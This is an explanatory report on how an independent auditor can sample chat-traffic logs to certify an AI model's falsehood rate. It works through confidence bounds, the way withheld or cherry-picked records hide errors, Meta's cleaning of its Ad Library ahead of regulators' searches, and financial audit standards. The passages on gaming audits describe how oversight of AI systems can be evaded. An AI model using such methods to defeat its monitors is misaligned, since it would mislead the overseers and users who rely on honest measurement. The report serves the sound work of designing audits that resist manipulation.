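# Auditor independence in selecting traffic samples for AI truthfulness certification

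## Certifying truthfulness from logs the developer holds

Under proposals for truthfulness certification, an outside certifier would estimate how often an AI language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, states falsehoods, and would issue a certificate if the rate stayed under a published limit. Nobody can check every answer from a product that millions of people use, so the certifier has to rely on a sample. The obvious source is the traffic log, the stored record of users' questions and the model's answers. The log belongs to the developer, the company that runs the model and wants the certificate. The auditor, the outside party that draws and grades the sample, therefore gets its evidence from the company it is assessing. Financial auditors have long worked in the same position, since companies keep their own books.

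### The proposal

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives an early and detailed version of the idea. It distinguishes honesty, which means stating what one believes, from truthfulness, which means stating what is true. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard, partly because an outsider can compare a statement with the world without first working out what a model "believes". They would penalise negligent falsehoods, which are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

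Evans and colleagues place certification before a system's release and leave suspected falsehoods after release to a separate process, adjudication. One certification method they suggest is average-case analysis, which counts falsehoods over some distribution of inputs. If the certifier divides falsehoods by claims, a developer can lower the rate by padding answers with obvious truths. This report therefore defines the falsehood rate as the share of answers that contain a falsehood under the certifier's grading rule. Padding does not lower this rate, but the measure gives developers some reason to keep answers short. It also counts a wrong date the same as dangerous medical advice. The paper addresses severity separately, through a deliberate search for a system's worst statements.

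Average-case testing is difficult because it needs many inputs that resemble those the system will receive in use. If a system errs on one input in a thousand, the test needs at least thousands of inputs. Hired testers may not behave like ordinary users, and automated testers may behave differently again, so a system could be truthful throughout certification and untruthful to real users later. Adjudication avoids this mismatch because it deals with real conversations. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest that evaluators might search each system's first few hundred conversations after release, where the users consent. They add that traffic from an older model could help in testing a minor update, since people would probably ask both models similar questions.

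A certificate based on traffic logs extends that suggestion. It also eases the paper's concern that a developer might submit one system for certification and deploy another. Remote users have no general way to check which software is answering them unless some part of the hardware or software is trusted (the problem of remote attestation). As a fallback, the paper proposes occasional audits, with developers caught cheating losing their certificates. Answers taken from live traffic come from the deployed system by definition, but the certificate then depends on the log accurately recording what that system did.

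### What developers measure now

OpenAI has already published error rates from its own ChatGPT traffic. They appear in *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the August 2025 system card for GPT-5. A system card is the report on safety and performance that a developer issues with a model. For gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, the chart reports 4.5% of claims as incorrect and 4.8% of responses as containing at least one major incorrect claim. The corresponding figures are 9.6% and 11.6% for gpt-5-main, and 12.7% and 22.0% for the older o3 model.

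These numbers are hard to compare across reports. The news site Aigazine, describing OpenAI's December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, reports that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses had a major error. The test used thousands of prompts designed to mirror real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI model with web access graded the responses. The article also lists GPT-5 Thinking, at 1.1% and 7.3%. Compared with the figures reported for GPT-5 Thinking a few months earlier, its share of incorrect claims fell by about three quarters, while its share of responses with a major error rose by half. A change in the conversations or the grading is a more likely explanation than a change in the model alone, but the percentages do not show which of the two changed.

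OpenAI's later system cards use traffic differently. For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, OpenAI took de-identified conversations "broadly representative" of recent traffic to the previous model, had the new model write a new final answer for each, and labelled the results automatically. This is close to what Evans and colleagues had in mind for minor updates, but OpenAI used it to estimate disallowed content rather than falsehood.

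OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) tests for falsehood using conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. It measures how often the new model makes any error on them and how often it repeats the error the user reported. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to error and that the results are not error rates for production. The section on hallucinations does not identify the grader. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026), which covers a smaller release, still reports its hallucination results under "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users".

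According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's card for its Claude Mythos Preview model reports separate results for invented facts, resistance to false premises and giving way under pressure. Such scores, like OpenAI's flagged conversations, are useful for comparing models, but a certificate needs the failure rate across everything users were told, obtained by someone other than the developer.

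### Population, frame, sample and bound

The population is every conversation the certificate covers, such as all those with one model between January and March, whether or not the developer logged them. The sampling frame is the list of records the auditor draws from. In a simple random sample, chance alone decides which entries are drawn, and every entry in the frame is equally likely.

Suppose the certifier allows a falsehood rate of 2%, a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic. The OpenAI figures above for responses with a major error are all higher. The auditor draws 3,000 answers at random from a log of many millions, grades them, and finds that 45 (1.5%) are false. But a model with a rate above 2% might produce only 45 false answers in 3,000 by chance, and the certifier wants to know how plausible that is.

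The upper confidence bound answers this. It is the highest falsehood rate still compatible with the sample at a stated confidence, here 95%. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding 45 or fewer false answers in 3,000 random ones is

P(X ≤ 45) = Σ C(3000, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(3000 − k), summed over k from 0 to 45.

At p = 1.5%, this probability is a little over one half, and at p = 2% it is about 2.6%. The bound is the value of p at which the probability is 5%, which is about 1.92%. Since this is below 2%, the model passes.

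The model would still pass with 47 false answers but would fail with 48. A model whose true rate of false answers is 1.5% would fail this test by chance about one time in three, so even a developer whose model deserves the certificate can gain from a favorable sample.

With a smaller sample, a fairly good model would pass even less often. If the sample were 300 answers, roughly the scale that Evans and colleagues suggest for a look at early conversations, a model could give at most one false answer and still pass. A model with a true rate of 1.5% would pass about 6% of the time. A few hundred conversations may be enough to catch a badly untruthful system, but they will rarely be enough to certify a fairly good one.

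This arithmetic assumes that each answer in the sample had probability p of being false, which holds if the auditor drew at random from the whole population. If somebody picked the records based on how they looked, the probability is a different number, and the formula gives a bound on that number instead. A bound computed from OpenAI's flagged conversations would be far too high for ordinary traffic, and one computed from conversations a developer chose as its best would be too low. Enlarging the sample would only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

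A perfectly random draw can still mislead if the frame lacks completeness, the property that every conversation in the population appears in it. Let m be the share of answers missing from the frame, f the falsehood rate among those present, and g the rate among those missing. Then

falsehood rate in the population = (1 − m) · f + m · g.

The sample provides information about f but none about g. If a tenth of all answers are missing and f is at its upper bound of 1.92%, the population rate exceeds 2% once g exceeds about 2.7%. That could happen without anyone hiding answers, if the missing conversations were somewhat harder than the rest.

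If the auditor assumed that every missing answer was false, the bound would stay under 2% only if the missing share, m, were below about 0.08%, or one answer in 1,200. An auditor who cannot establish that the log is this close to complete needs other evidence about the missing answers.

### One conversation on its way to the auditor

Suppose a user asks whether she can take ibuprofen with lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, and the model replies that the two do not interact. This is false, because ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril, and the combination can harm the kidneys. Her conversation belongs to the population, so it should have the same chance as any other of being among the 3,000. Before an auditor can count the false answer, the developer has to serve, log, retain, de-identify, select and deliver it, and then somebody has to grade it correctly.

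A product may run several models under one name, and their accuracy may differ substantially, as it did between gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. If the certificate covers one model but another answered a user, that conversation is outside the certified population, so the record has to show which model answered. The developer may also give an auditor's account, or the account of a customer it considers important, a more careful configuration than everyone else gets.

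Next, the developer's servers write the exchange to the log. It may be missing from the log because of a fault, because a contract with a business customer forbids logging, or because the user chose a private mode. The logged text can also differ from what appeared on the user's screen, for example if a safety filter replaced the answer after the model produced it and the log kept the earlier version.

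The log shrinks further as records expire on a schedule and users delete them. An auditor who examines January's traffic in June will see only the records that remain, and these may not be representative. If users tend to delete conversations that went badly, the falsehood rate among the remaining records will drop even if the developer does nothing.

The developer removes details that could identify the user before outsiders see a conversation. OpenAI used de-identified conversations for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and a certifier would probably have to as well. De-identification can destroy evidence that an answer was false. If the software replaces the name of a drug with a blank, for example, a grader can no longer tell that the answer about it was wrong. The developer may also hold back whole categories as too sensitive to share, and medical questions may be the first it withholds.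 Removing a class of records before the auditor draws the sample is pre-filtering, even if the developer's reasons are legitimate. The formula for missing answers still applies, with the medical conversations as m.

Selection is the stage people usually worry about, because it allows cherry-picking, the choice of individual records because they look good. A developer who picks the records may leave out her conversation. Having the auditor pick them doesn't fully solve the problem, because the auditor chooses from a list that has already been through everything described above.

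The developer then has to deliver the chosen records to the auditor. Suppose that 2,960 of the 3,000 arrive, the developer says the other 40 files are corrupted, and 45 of those delivered are false. Leaving out the 40 gives a rate of 1.52% and a pass. Counting them as false gives 85 in 3,000, or 2.8%, and a clear failure. The certifier should decide how to treat missing files before the draw, when nobody knows whom the choice will favour. The auditor can find missing files by counting what arrives, but this won't reveal whether any files have been edited.

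In the last step, someone grades the answer, and a grader who does not know about the interaction will mark it true. If graders catch only 80% of falsehoods and never mark a true answer false, 45 detected errors imply about 56 real ones, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1.92% to 2.4%. Evans and colleagues would let the people behind a system present evidence in defence of its statements, which is fair, since graders can also mark true statements false. But a developer has no reason to contest a false answer that was marked true. If only developers' objections lead to a second review, every correction will lower the measured error rate. The auditor can avoid this by also regrading a random sample of the answers marked true.

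A lost file, a deletion rule or a privacy filter may remove answers from the logs without any bad intent, but this affects the bound as much as deliberate removal would. An auditor who looks only for signs of bad faith would miss most of the ways the ibuprofen answer could be left out of the count.

### Three meanings of independence

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises on telecommunications and internet policy, considered the general case for outside auditors in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). It acknowledges that self-assessment has advantages, since developers have access to the relevant material and internal evaluation was then the more mature practice. But it concludes that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough, because companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. One comment it cites calls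 self-certification by developers "a clear conflict of interest".

In a test based on traffic samples, "independent" can refer to who pays the auditor, who selects the sample, or who knows the selection in advance. An arrangement can be independent in any one of these senses but not the others.

Who pays the auditor mostly affects its judgement. An auditor who hopes the developer will hire it again next year may grade borderline answers generously or accept the 40 corrupted files too readily. Paying the auditor from public funds does not improve the sample, however. If the developer picks the 3,000 conversations, the 95% bound is no more reliable with a government-funded auditor than with one the developer pays. An auditor paid by the developer still has a sound sample if it draws at random from a complete frame, though its grading may be biased.

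The 1.92% figure is meaningful only if the records were picked at random, so the auditor has to control the selection. That includes control over the list from which the records are drawn. If the developer prepares the list, the developer decides which records can be drawn, even if the auditor generates its own random numbers.

Advance knowledge can spoil a sample even when the auditor chose it independently. Suppose the auditor decides to examine all traffic from a randomly chosen week in March and tells the developer in February so that its engineers can prepare the export. The developer can then run the model more cautiously that week, letting it search the web more often or decline more questions. The export would be authentic and complete, but that week's falsehood rate would be a poor guide to the rest of the quarter. If the auditor instead names the week in April, the developer can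 no longer change how the model behaved in March. But if the records' contents have not yet been fixed, a developer that learns which ones the auditor will examine can still alter them.

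## How a sample chosen by the developer misleads

If the developer chooses which records the auditor grades, the sample can have a lower falsehood rate than the population even when every record in it is genuine. This can result from dishonesty or from routine data maintenance.

### Cherry-picking, pre-filtering and narrow definitions

A developer who picks conversations one at a time can bias the sample, with or without meaning to. Suppose an auditor asks for 3,000 conversations and an engineer at the developer scrolls through the log to collect them. She skips those that end after a single answer because they look useless to a grader, but some of those users may have left because the answer was bad. A less scrupulous engineer would read the answers and skip the ones he recognised as false.

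Pre-filtering removes a whole class of records by a rule. Developers usually have an innocent reason to remove spam, because automated accounts can send a chatbot large volumes of junk. A developer may also withhold every conversation that its safety filter flagged, since some contain instructions that outsiders should not receive. A self-serving rule would drop conversations in which the user complained about the answer, perhaps on the grounds that another team is already reviewing them. These conversations are especially likely to contain errors, so dropping them could remove many falsehoods at once.

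A class of records can also disappear through a configuration mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, switched off the filters that block dangerous biological content. It also switched off the logging, so flagged chats never reached any review. The raw transcripts survived, and when Anthropic later ran one of its models over them, the model rated 1,197 as high risk. An auditor could have drawn these chats from the raw transcripts but not from the filter's records.

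Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, provides a comparable case of dropped complaints. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints Reuters' prize-winning articles on the company, which draw on internal documents. According to a 2023 document, safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. Counting only the reports Meta upheld would therefore have captured about one valid report in 25. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view" of its approach to scams.

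Narrowing the definition of eligible traffic changes what the certificate covers without altering the log. A certifier whose graders read only English may reasonably limit a certificate to English conversations, provided the certificate mentions this. But a developer could look at its error rates first, notice that the model errs least when it searches the web, and propose that only "researched answers" are eligible. Even if the auditor then sampled at random from a complete list of eligible answers and computed a valid bound, most readers would think the certificate covered the whole product. The certifier can guard against this by fixing the definition before anyone computes error rates and by printing the excluded share of traffic on the certificate.

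A narrow definition can also lower the count of bad items. When police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23% broke the platform's rules. The rest, according to an internal presentation, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A narrow grading rule for a truthfulness certificate could have the same effect, which is one reason for the certifier, not the developer, to write that rule.

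### How much a small withheld share can hide

The earlier equation for missing answers also covers answers that the developer withholds. Let p be the falsehood rate in the population, w the share withheld, q the falsehood rate among the withheld answers, and s the rate in the traffic the auditor sees. The false answers on show and the false answers withheld add up to all the false answers, so

p = (1 − w)s + wq.

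Rearranging this gives the error in what the auditor sees:

s − p = w(s − q).

The error is the withheld share of traffic multiplied by the difference between the falsehood rates of the withheld and disclosed traffic. Withholding even a small share can therefore distort the result substantially if its falsehood rate is high enough.

A model with a true rate of false answers of 3% exceeds the example limit of 2%. In a million answers, 30,000 are false. The developer withholds 20,000 answers (2% of the traffic), of which 15,300 (76.5%) are false. The remaining 980,000 answers include 14,700 false ones, a rate of 1.5%. An auditor who draws 3,000 of these at random should expect about 45 false answers, the result that earned the certificate in the earlier example. With a random sample of the same size from all the traffic, the auditor would expect 90, and the model would have less than one chance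 in 100,000 of passing.

To find a group of answers that is 76.5% false, the developer needs a good way to spot falsehoods. Complaints would help, and so would an automated fact-checker of the kind OpenAI already uses to grade responses. With a cruder rule, the developer can achieve the same reduction by withholding more answers. The table shows the share of answers a developer would have to withhold to make an actual falsehood rate of 3% look like 1.5%.

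| Falsehood rate in the withheld traffic | Share of traffic withheld |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% |
| 76.5% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 5.3% |
| 15% | 11.1% |
| 6% | 33.3% |

A developer could produce the result in the 15% row without fact-checking any answers, and possibly without bad intent. If medical and legal questions made up a ninth of the traffic and the model got 15% of them wrong, a privacy rule that excluded both subjects would halve the measured error rate.

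Removing records can also make a model look worse. Suppose 20% of the prompts in a log are spam. Because these prompts are trivial, only 0.5% of the answers to them are false, compared with 2% of the other answers. The rate for the whole log is 1.7%, and removing the spam raises it to 2%. Which rate is correct depends on whether the certificate covers automated accounts, so the certifier has to decide that before looking at either number.

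The auditor can estimate s, the share of false answers in the traffic the developer supplied, but not q, the share in the traffic it withheld. Suppose s is 1.5% and the auditor knows that the developer withheld 2% of all traffic. Then p, the share of false answers in all traffic, is 1.47% if every withheld answer was true and 3.47% if every one was false. The width of this range equals w, the withheld share, so tests that put an upper limit on w also limit how wrong the certificate can be.

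### Why millions of records do not make up for selection

A developer might offer to compensate for imperfect selection with volume, by handing over millions of conversations in place of a few thousand. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for what this would achieve:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The error is the falsehood rate in the sample minus the rate in the population, p. The fraction of the population in the sample is f. The standard deviation of falsehood across the population is σ, which equals √(p(1 − p)) for a yes-or-no property. The correlation between inclusion and falsehood is ρ. To calculate it, one would mark every record in the population 1 or 0 for whether it is in the sample and 1 or 0 for whether it is false, then correlate the two columns. A negative ρ means that false answers are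 less likely than true ones to be in the sample.

The falsehood rate in the sample is the average of the two columns' product divided by f, the average of the inclusion column. Subtracting the population's falsehood rate leaves the covariance of the two columns divided by f. The covariance is the columns' correlation multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the inclusion column is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the expression above.

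Because this is only algebra, it holds for any sample, however it was obtained. It assumes that the recorded values are correct, so grading mistakes or edits to the log add further error.

Suppose the population is 1 billion answers, the true falsehood rate is 3%, and the developer supplies 20 million records of its own choosing with a correlation of −0.005. Then f is 0.02, √(0.98/0.02) is 7, and σ is √(0.03 × 0.97), or about 0.171. The error is

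−0.005 × 7 × 0.171 ≈ −0.006,

so the sample shows a falsehood rate of about 2.4%. The usual 95% margin of error for 20 million records would be less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so someone who treated the sample as random would be almost certain of a figure that is 0.6 points too low.

To express how little such a sample is worth, Meng computes an effective sample size, the number of random records that would give an error of the same typical size. It is approximately

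f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ² = (0.02/0.98) × 40,000 ≈ 816.

The 20 million records therefore give an estimate about as accurate as one from 800 random records. The 3,000 random answers in the example certificate would give a better estimate with a tiny fraction of the grading. Drawing 3,000 at random from the 20 million would not fix the problem, because estimates from that draw would also centre on 2.4%.

In this example, a correlation of −0.005 means that the sample includes about 1.6% of all false answers and 2.0% of all true ones, so a false answer is about a fifth less likely to be included. Meng cautions against judging such correlations by the usual standards, because the arithmetic limits how large they can be. The lowest possible value here is about −0.025, which would mean that the sample contained no false answers. At about −0.0126, false answers would be half as likely as true ones to be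 included, and 1.5% of the sampled answers would be false.

Adding records helps if it raises the fraction of the population that the auditor sees. With 500 million records, half the population, and the same correlation, the error would shrink to less than a tenth of a point, but the sample would still be only as accurate as about 40,000 random records. In a random sample the correlation is typically around 1/√N, or 0.00003 for a billion answers, which is why a few thousand random records can be enough for a population of any size.

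The value −0.005 comes from Meng's analysis of a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election, where it was the correlation between willingness to report a vote and support for Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. This happened without anyone having to rig the survey, and a developer with a certificate at stake could bias a sample more than voters' reluctance biased this one. No one has published a comparable figure for chat logs, so the example shows the effect of a correlation that size, not the size an auditor should expect.

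*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) reports a more extreme case, a survey of Facebook users that collected about 250,000 responses a week on COVID-19 vaccination. By May 2021 it overestimated the share of US adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. In April its effective sample size was below 10. The polling company Ipsos surveyed a panel of about 1,000 people recruited from a probability sample of postal addresses. Its estimate was off by about 4 points in mid-May, and the official figure fell within its margin of error in 10 of 11 rounds.

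Bradley and colleagues could measure these errors because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was counting the doses. There is no such count of an AI model's falsehoods. The auditor also can't calculate ρ from the sample, because every record in it has an inclusion score of 1, and a correlation needs some records that score 0. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) applies Meng's result to the image collections that researchers use to test machine-learning systems, and also concludes that bias can't be estimated from a sample alone.

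### Can a representativeness check replace control of selection?

As a compromise, a developer might propose to choose the records itself, so that it can keep private material from outsiders, and let the auditor check that the sample resembles the traffic as a whole. The auditor could use summary statistics to compare languages, countries, subjects, conversation lengths and times of day without reading a billion conversations. If these matched, the auditor would treat the sample as random.

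Comparing the sample with the overall traffic would catch some problems, including much of the careless pre-filtering. If medical questions are 10% of the traffic but 1% of the sample, something has gone wrong with the sampling, and the auditor can ask the developer about it.

A sample can match the full traffic on every trait the auditor compares and still have a different falsehood rate. Suppose medical questions are 10% of the traffic, and the model gets 12% of them wrong and 2% of everything else wrong, for an overall rate of 3%. The developer's sample could also be 10% medical questions but contain easier questions of both kinds, so that the model gets 6% of the medical questions and 1% of the others wrong. The sample would then show a rate of 1.5%. The auditor could split the medical questions more finely, by drug or by length, but the sampled questions could still be easier within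 every smaller group. To compare the falsehood rates directly, the auditor would have to grade a random sample of the whole log, which would make the developer's sample unnecessary.

The US Census Bureau weighted one of the vaccination surveys, Household Pulse, by age, sex, state, education and race, so that the weighted respondents closely resembled the adult population on these traits. Bradley and colleagues found that the survey still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points, even though the Bureau was trying to get the right answer. Within the same age group and level of education, the people who answered were evidently more likely to be vaccinated than those who did not.

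The problem is harder when the company wants a misleading result. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) and *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) both found that deliberately curated samples can pass statistical checks of representativeness in fairness audits, which test whether an automated system treats groups of people differently.

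Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors not to let the audited company choose the sample freely and, where possible, to keep access to the full dataset or the right to request more samples. They also recommend requiring sufficiently large samples and combining several statistical tests, since each test is sensitive to different kinds of mismatch. They consider sample size the most effective of these measures in practice. On one of their seven datasets, some manipulated samples of 2,000 records went undetected, but the tests caught every manipulated sample of 4,000 records. On several other datasets, some manipulated samples went undetected even at the larger size.

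This advice is consistent with Meng's result. A larger sample makes a test more likely to detect a problem, but it doesn't correct the estimate if the problem goes undetected.

The fairness results only partly apply to chat logs. Lafargue and colleagues worked mainly with tables in which each row is a person and each column is a fact such as age or income. They note that the same tests can be run on text once software has converted it into lists of numbers, but that ordinary distances between these lists may not reflect differences in meaning. They suggest first converting the data into a form that places similar meanings close together, which they tried with photographs of faces.

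Falsehood is probably a harder case than either. "Ibuprofen and lisinopril interact" and "ibuprofen and lisinopril do not interact" are nearly the same sentence, and a test that compares the general content of two sets of conversations could easily miss the difference. Fairness auditors also have the outcome they care about recorded in their data, whereas nobody has graded most of the answers in a traffic log. The developer must also find false answers before it can leave them out, but it has the whole log and as much time as it likes to run a grading model over it.

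If the auditor gets access to the full log, as Lafargue and colleagues recommend, there is little reason to check the developer's sample against it, because drawing a random sample from the log takes less effort. Representativeness checks are still useful when, for instance, a regulator reviews an old audit, because a failed check is good evidence of a problem. However, a passed check gives little information about the falsehood rate.

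### Meta's Ad Library

Regulators can be misled even when they choose what to look at themselves. Meta's public database, the Ad Library, lets anyone search the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram by keyword. In 2024, Japanese regulators were unhappy about fraudulent investment schemes and fake celebrity endorsements on the two platforms. In an article of 31 December 2025, which the Pulitzer Prizes reprint, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters used internal documents to describe how Meta responded.

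Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity, which would have cost it revenue. Its staff realised that regulators were using Ad Library searches as a "simple test" of how well Meta was dealing with scams. They worked out which keywords and celebrity names Japanese users searched for most when looking for fraudulent ads, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to one document, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Staff later reported finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of that week. A prominent legislator told local media that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule.

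Meta then used the method elsewhere. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a fuller reprint of the Reuters article, includes a document about keyword lists for individual countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". Meta also changed the library so that searches returned only active ads by default. This setting is sensible for finding out what is running today, but it leaves out the scam ads Meta has already caught, which anyone estimating how many the public has seen would need to count.

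Stone told Reuters that removing scam ads from the library was not misleading, because Meta was also removing them from its platforms. He said that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platform, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% over the past year. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater".

Stone's point is correct but incomplete. The deletions were real, but suppose a platform carries a million ads, of which 50,000 are scams, and the regulators' usual searches return 2,000 of those. If the company deletes the 2,000, the searches return no scams, while 4.8% of the remaining ads are still scams. The search results are accurate, but they no longer give the regulators any indication of the wider problem. Meta did run a broader enforcement campaign in Japan at the same time, but Reuters gives no independent count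 of scam ads there before and after, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement was real.

Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission* that on 3 December the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta is breaking EU law by failing to protect users from scam ads. The finding concerns how Meta assessed and reduced the risk, and Meta can reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

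*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) treats the Ad Library case as an example of what can go wrong when a company can observe its auditor's queries. The Japanese regulators did not depend on Meta for their pay, and they picked their own search terms. But the terms were predictable, and Meta could change the results before anyone searched. An auditor who tested a chatbot every quarter with the same well-known medical questions would be in the same position, because the developer could correct those answers and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

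## How financial auditors choose their own samples

Financial auditors work from books that their clients keep, so the profession has rules for drawing samples that the client cannot influence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many other countries adopt, some with local additions. These standards deal with invoices and inventory, but an auditor of chat logs could use many of them almost unchanged.

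### Rules for drawing the sample

Under the PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, the auditor should select a sample that is likely to represent the population, so every item needs some chance of selection. The international sampling standard, ISA 530, has the same requirement. Ireland's audit regulator, the Irish Auditing and Accounting Supervisory Authority (IAASA), publishes a local edition, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022).

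Auditors may also pick out particular items, such as very large payments or ones that look suspicious. But under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, which covers audit evidence, they cannot project the results from those items to the rest of the population. It follows that they cannot project results from items the client picked either.

In an example in AS 2315, an auditor is willing to rely on a control, such as a manager's signature on each payment, if staff skip it no more than 5% of the time. If the auditor examines 60 payments and finds no lapses, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% is acceptably low. With two or more lapses, the auditor may conclude that this risk is too high. The reasoning is the same as for the upper confidence bound. If the true rate of lapses were 5%, the chance of drawing 60 payments without one would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. For the 2% limit in the example certificate,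 the corresponding sample is 149 answers with no falsehoods. A model with a true rate of 1.5% would produce such a sample only about one time in ten, so a certifier that wants to pass such models needs a larger sample.

The accounting rules are too loose for a truthfulness certificate because they allow haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a fixed method while trying not to favour any kind. The FRC, the UK's audit regulator, notes in its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* that the choice of approach can make a significant difference to a sample's size and composition. An auditor picking conversations haphazardly might avoid very long ones without noticing. The formula for the bound requires each item to have a known probability of being drawn, which only random selection provides.

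The standards also cover records that the auditor selects but cannot examine, like the 40 corrupted files in the earlier example. Under ISA 530, an auditor who cannot test an item, and has no suitable alternative test, must count it as an error. AS 2315 has much the same effect for account balances. The auditor considers whether the missing items could change the conclusion and, if they could, should look for other evidence and consider what the gap suggests about management's honesty. In the example, the model passes with up to 47 false answers in 3,000. If the auditor has found 45, two missing files cannot change the result, but three could turn a pass into a failure.

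If auditors replaced a missing record with another random one, a developer could claim to have lost its worst answers and have them replaced with ones that are likely to be better. ISA 530 allows a replacement only where the test does not apply to the selected item, as when the auditor selects a cheque that the company had properly cancelled. In a chat log, a similar item might be a test message from the developer's own staff, if the certificate covers only outside users.

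Developers may also argue that some errors should not count. Suppose the auditor finds 50 false answers, and the developer shows that six came from a faulty search tool that it repaired the next day. Without those six, the model passes. ISA 530 lets auditors treat an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, and only after extra work to establish that it does not represent the population. Even then, they must consider its effect. If the certificate covers what users were told during the quarter, the six should count because real users received those answers.

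### Testing in two directions

When a furniture maker sells chairs to a shop, its warehouse fills in a shipping document, its office sends an invoice, and a clerk enters the sale in the ledger, the company's list of transactions. An auditor can start from the ledger entry and look for the invoice and the shipping document. If neither exists, the company may have invented the sale. The auditor can also start from the shipping document and look for the ledger entry. If there isn't one, the company has left out a real sale.

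In vouching, auditors work back from the ledger to the documents. This tests what AS 1105 calls existence or occurrence, meaning that recorded transactions happened. Tracing goes from the documents to the ledger and tests whether the ledger is complete.

The source of a sample matters because an auditor can't select an entry that was never recorded. Suppose a company made 10,000 shipments and left 500 of the sales out of its ledger. An auditor could check all 9,500 ledger entries, find perfect documents for each, and still not discover the missing 500. An auditor who drew just 60 shipping documents at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one without a ledger entry. AS 2315 therefore recommends sampling from a source that includes the omitted items. To find unrecorded debts, for example, an auditor can look at payments made after the end of the year and check whether the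 company had recorded the bills.

An auditor could apply vouching to a chat log by taking a logged conversation and looking for evidence that a real user had it, such as billing records or a copy that the user agrees to share. This could reveal that a developer had padded its log with easy questions from its own software. For tracing, the auditor would start with a conversation known from another source and look for it in the log. The auditor could use conversations that volunteers have saved, or planted queries, which are questions the auditor sent earlier as an ordinary user.

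Completeness is the more urgent of the two for a truthfulness certificate, because a developer can lower the falsehood rate with far fewer changes by deleting false answers than by adding true ones. To make a rate of 3% in a million answers look like 1.5%, it could delete about 15,000 false answers or add a million invented answers that contain no errors. The developer is therefore more like a company that hides debts by omitting entries than one that inflates sales by adding them.

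AS 1105 allows auditors to examine every item, especially where they can automate the test, and a certifier could likewise run an AI grader over the whole log. That would eliminate the uncertainty from sampling, but the certifier would still need tracing to check for traffic the developer had not logged.

### Checking records that the client produces

Auditors often rely on lists that the client's software generates, such as all the invoices from March. AS 1105 requires them to test the accuracy and completeness of such a list, or the company's controls over them. ISA 500, the international standard on evidence, has a similar requirement, which also appears in IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023). An export from a traffic log would be this kind of list. The auditor could compare exported records with the live database, or check who can delete records and whether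 deletions leave a trace.

Controls are weaker evidence when managers can override them. The IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), the international standard on fraud, tells auditors to assume in every audit that managers might do so, however low the risk appears. It warns that an override may leave little or no visible evidence when software transfers information automatically. Auditors must therefore obtain evidence that the population of accounting entries is complete, and may need to consider whether it stayed intact through every stage of processing. For a chat log, those stages would include the privacy filter and the export.

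The PCAOB has a separate rule for information that comes from outside but reaches the auditor through the client, such as an electronic bank statement. The auditor should find out how the client received and handled the information, then test whether the client changed it or test the controls that would prevent changes. The PCAOB (2025) applies the rule to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. A chat record is partly this kind of information, because the user wrote the question and the developer's system produced the answer. An auditor therefore has reason to check that the developer changed neither the question nor the answer, since editing the question alone can make a false answer true.

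Evidence is also more reliable if the auditor obtains it directly. ISA 240 (Revised) suggests extracting data straight from the client's systems when there is a risk that the client will manipulate it. An auditor who queries the traffic log has better evidence than one who receives a file from the developer, although the query will still miss anything the developer never logged.

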